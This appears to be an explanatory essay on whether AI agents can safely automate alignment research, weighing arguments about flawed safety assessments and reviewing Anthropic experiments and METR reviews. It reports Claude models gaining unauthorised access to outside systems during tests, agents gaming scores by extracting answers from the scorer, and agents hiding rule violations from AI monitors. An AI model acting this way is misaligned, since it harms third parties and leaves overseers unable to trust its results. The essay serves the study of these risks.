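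Developers could try to keep the difference in ability small by having a trusted model check a slightly stronger one, which would then check the next. The risk of failure grows with each step. If each of five steps has an independent 90% chance of success, all five succeed only 59% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require each step to succeed about 98% of the time. An error that every model in the chain shares would pass all five checks.

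## Whether alignment research is a special case

Developers also hope to align future AI with roughly this kind of chain, in which each model checks the next. At every step, somebody has to decide whether the new model is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues call the basis for that decision an overall safety assessment, which uses all the available research to estimate the probability that the new model is not scheming.

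Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with no hidden goals could still produce a safety assessment that looks convincing and is badly wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. A scheming model could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, in which case the developer would at least know that the problem was unsolved.

The case for treating alignment research as special starts from the difficulty of measuring an advanced model's safety directly. Researchers have to rely on proxies, and people's judgement about what the proxies imply is systematically flawed. Errors in research done by AI will be harder to spot than errors in human research, and a wrong verdict may cause irreversible harm before anyone corrects it. Other fields have some of these problems, so the case depends on alignment having all of them at once.

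### Judging safety through proxies

Giving a powerful model a real chance to do serious damage, just to find out whether it would, would be reckless. Its developer can instead test the model's honesty in staged situations, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or train a small model to misbehave and see whether a detection method works on it. Each result concerns a staged situation or a different model, so somebody has to judge how far it applies to the real case.

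A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasted alignment research with capabilities research, which developers can ultimately judge by objective measures such as revenue. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, no matter how hard people work on automating alignment research.

The need for proxies is hard to dispute for very capable models, but current models sometimes misbehave where people can observe the real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Even this direct evidence requires judgement, because a model that breaks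 into a computer it believes is simulated might not do so if it knew the computer was real.

The claim that people's judgement is systematically flawed has less support. Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on cases from the history of science, such as the aether. They acknowledge that physicists corrected their mistakes because hypotheses in physics are easy to test, and that correction has worked less well in psychology. They do not measure how often alignment researchers misjudge a result.

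Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so some of them must be wrong. Errors in the same direction make a task hard to supervise and not just fuzzy, but disagreement alone does not show that researchers make such errors. The closest evidence of them comes from research on language models, where the experts in Si and colleagues' study overrated an AI's proposals much more than human ones.

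Judgement also affects work that looks well defined. An agent that attacks a model to find its faults has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret the record of the test and how to present the results. As automation advances, agents may also design the measures of alignment, and a flaw in one of these measures would affect all the research that used it.

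### Why AI errors might be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

The best-supported reason is optimisation pressure, which comes from training models on what human judges approve of. In the 2024 experiment with human evaluators, training on a flawed reward made a model's errors harder to catch. Human researchers also write to please referees and funders. Bowkis and colleagues think that training optimises AI work for approval more strongly than these incentives shape human work. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference.

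AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human mistakes might not think to check the file name. But this example doesn't show that strange mistakes are harder to find overall. Some would be absurd enough to stand out, and a team that had seen the file-name problem once could search for it automatically.

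Agents can also produce more research than people can read. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents produced far more methods than a person could have checked by rerunning them. There is good evidence from software that review becomes less thorough as output grows. But a developer can choose to produce less or hire more reviewers, so this problem is easier to avoid than the others.

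Correlated errors are another concern, because copies of one model share weights and training data, and even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can also converge on the same ideas. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine Claude agents that worked in parallel on an alignment problem at Anthropic. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few, such as training a model on its own outputs. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept their work more varied and improved the results, so developers can reduce this kind of correlation.

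Lastly, a way to align superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow, because it uses unfamiliar concepts or patterns that a model has learned from vast amounts of data. This is a forecast, and current evidence points the other way. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' ideas than they would have spent proposing such ideas themselves. But they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

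### Ten tests with one assumption in common

Correlation between studies can make a safety assessment wrong even if each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten assume the "persona selection model", a theory that, roughly, explains a language model's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers lose their value.

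Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a safe model passes each of ten tests 80% of the time and an unsafe one passes 40% of the time, and that before testing the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the tests are independent, a safe model passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and an unsafe one with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. After ten passes, the probability that the model is unsafe is

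0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) = 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on a false assumption, in which case any model passes every test. The chance of ten passes becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰, or 19.7%, for a safe model and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰, or 10.0%, for an unsafe one. The probability that a model with ten passes is unsafe is then 10.0/(10.0 + 19.7), or about 34%.

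| Tests, all passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 36% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 48% |

After about the fourth pass, each further pass raises the estimated risk that the model is unsafe. Even a safe model should fail one test in five, so a long run of passes suggests that something is wrong with the tests. Ten passes raise the probability that the assumption behind the tests is false from 10% to 67%. If it is false, the results provide no evidence about safety and the risk is back at 50%. An eleventh pass on the same kind of test would raise the overall risk to 36%, whereas a pass on an equally accurate test that did not depend on the assumption would lower it to 20%.

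The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, since a false assumption need not make every model pass every test. If it instead lets safe and unsafe models alike pass each test 80% of the time, the risk after ten passes is about 9%. This is much lower than 34%, but still more than 90 times the figure for independent tests.

A developer who knew about the shared assumption could allow for it, as the calculation does. The danger is assumptions that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues add that studies can be related as a group even when no two of them are. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, knowing the first result, the second result or whether they match doesn't help you predict either of the other two facts, but any two of the facts determine the third. Checking studies in pairs would miss this kind of connection.

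The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it could not do so would fail at the same time.

An agent could pick out a few key papers for people to combine, but the developer would then have to trust its choice. Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems draw networks of the dependencies between pieces of evidence, which helps with the dependencies they know about. Debate and similar oversight methods do not yet solve the problem, because they mostly break a claim into logical steps, while a safety assessment has to combine uncertain and related probabilities.

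There is good evidence that models share errors, and the arithmetic shows that hidden correlation could ruin a safety assessment. Nobody knows how much hidden correlation real alignment studies have. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on sets of related events to see whether they combine the evidence correctly.

### Whether mistakes come to light in time

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot safely rely on experience to correct their mistakes, because a developer that trusts an overly optimistic assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

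Correction has worked so far, but it can be slow. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. An AI agent had helped select the transcripts, and it missed some in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. They included the fourth break-in, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

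Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The company corrected its mistake within weeks of the first announcement, but about seven months after the incident.

External evaluators also depend on feedback from real use. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR would have been less confident in its verdict if the model had not been in public use for several weeks. The review could not take the January break-in into account because nobody yet knew about it.

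Releasing a model and watching what happens is a reasonable way to gather evidence if the model cannot cause a catastrophe, but if it can, the evidence may arrive too late. No current case tests the claim about catastrophic models, which is a forecast about how dangerous future models will be and whether smaller failures will give enough warning first. Proponents of gradual automation hope that each model will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that methods that worked on one will still mostly work on the next.

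### Carlsmith's case for automating the research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered many of the same difficulties a year earlier, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025). He is more hopeful, mainly because much alignment research looks like ordinary empirical science. Researchers test hypotheses with experiments, and people have a fairly good record of evaluating such work.

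Like Jan Leike, Carlsmith aims first for a system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. To solve alignment without AI, people would have to be able to recognise good alignment research. The same ability should help them evaluate AI research of a similar level.

Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in this argument. When people judge a colleague's work, they usually have reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get the right answer, and they rely on this as well as on the work's contents. They may have less evidence that an AI was trying to get the right answer, and would then have to examine its work more closely.

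Carlsmith is also encouraged that other fields have similar problems. If nobody can evaluate AI research properly, this will slow capabilities research and much other profitable work, so companies will try hard to solve the problem. But those fields may be able to tolerate more errors, and the solutions may come too late, after AI has begun to improve itself very quickly.

Conceptual research, such as judging whether an argument about future systems is sound, is harder to evaluate than empirical research, so Carlsmith would automate the empirical part first. Agents could then run a huge number of experiments on oversight methods, how training generalises and ways to detect scheming. Developers could use the methods that worked to evaluate conceptual research. They could also use the agents to look for evidence that AI is dangerous, which might persuade people to slow down.

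Bowkis and colleagues would object that the two parts are hard to separate. Somebody has to judge whether an oversight method that worked in an experiment will also work on a stronger model, and that judgment is itself hard to supervise. But they recommend many of the same experiments. In one, a team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with help from AI. This would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses.

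The two sides therefore disagree more about how far to trust the results than about what to do next. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that failure is quite possible, including for practical reasons. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work for a model to learn from, and developers may not spend enough time or money on it.

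### Agents that improve a score

Two studies at Anthropic tried the first part of Carlsmith's plan in 2026. Both gave agents a problem with a numerical score.

In the April study, the problem was how to improve weak-to-strong training. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If the teacher is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student is 70%, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between teacher and ceiling.

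Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% after five more days. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

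- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. In programming, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more errors.
- They trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next round of models.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose.
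- They ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they no longer needed the weak model's guidance.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Some of them stopped only under very strict submission limits, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. In mathematics and programming, the shortcuts also worked on harder or different data from the same field, so testing on such data did not expose them. The 97% came from the chatbot task, which the researchers used for the main experiment because it was harder to game. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so that figure is probably somewhat too high as well.

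The ideas only partly carried over to new settings. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and programming, but another worked on mathematics and not programming. The researchers then tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not drawn on the model's knowledge well enough, and they had not yet tried several obvious alternatives.

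### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, was better protected against gaming. Its agents worked on small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten faults included deception, flattery, power-seeking, and confident answers to questions the model could not answer. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one processor.

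The agents never saw the test questions. Before training began, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change afterwards. Two AI monitors checked the code against the rules and the description. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the method failed to improve on any one of them. An evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

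The highest-scoring methods reduced all ten faults on another benchmark the agents did not know about. According to Anthropic, the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect score. They also did better than the original models in almost all the automated audits, which were conversations of one to five turns. When the agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

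The comparison with human researchers covered seven of the ten faults. The 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it benefited from luck. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. The study concludes that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

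The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and the researchers excluded those. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, and some built training data that imitated the benchmark. Others hid rule violations, such as using benchmark data, to pass the review. The rate is low, but it includes only the cheating the monitors caught.

### What a measurable target leaves untested

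These results support Carlsmith's expectation that agents can do useful empirical work. They provide less evidence about the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, because both studies deliberately chose problems that a computer could score. The August study cites that argument as a reason to start with measurable faults. Its examples of alignment work that is hard to supervise are scalable oversight and finding out what a model knows but does not say.

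A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. In the August study, deception meant that a model, under pressure, stated something it knew to be false. A model could improve on that measure and still mislead people by leaving facts out, or lie once it had more to gain. The automated audits covered a wider range of behaviour, but they also looked for faults that researchers had already described. The problem is hardest when a model understands the tests well enough to pass them on purpose, and these models were much too weak to do that.

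The agents also did not have to combine their findings into a verdict on whether a model was safe. Wen and colleagues think the main limit on alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, automation gives people more time for the fuzzy work, which helps as long as they keep doing it. The risk that worries Bowkis and colleagues grows if agents take over that work too, unless their skill at scored problems carries over to it.

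One proposal is to have an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The better its predictions, the more of the original information the new studies would have preserved. This would make checking easier because people would have less to read and fewer correlations to consider. But an accurate summary of mistaken research would also score well, so people would still need to check the research.

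### METR's doubts about a verdict of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is an example of an overall safety assessment. Its section on misalignment rests on a chain of eight claims, one of which is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of those models.

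Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could weaken both the direct tests and the experience with earlier models at once, much like the false assumption behind the ten tests.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than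 the public evidence suggested.

A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose an assessment finds low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still see a 42% chance of high risk after a finding of low risk. The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities is stronger for now, but it will weaken as models improve, and assessments will then have to rely more on evidence about alignment.

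Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

METR had much more access for two further reviews in November, both about using AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

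Even with the extra access, the evidence was hard to combine. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so outside readers cannot check how METR weighed it.
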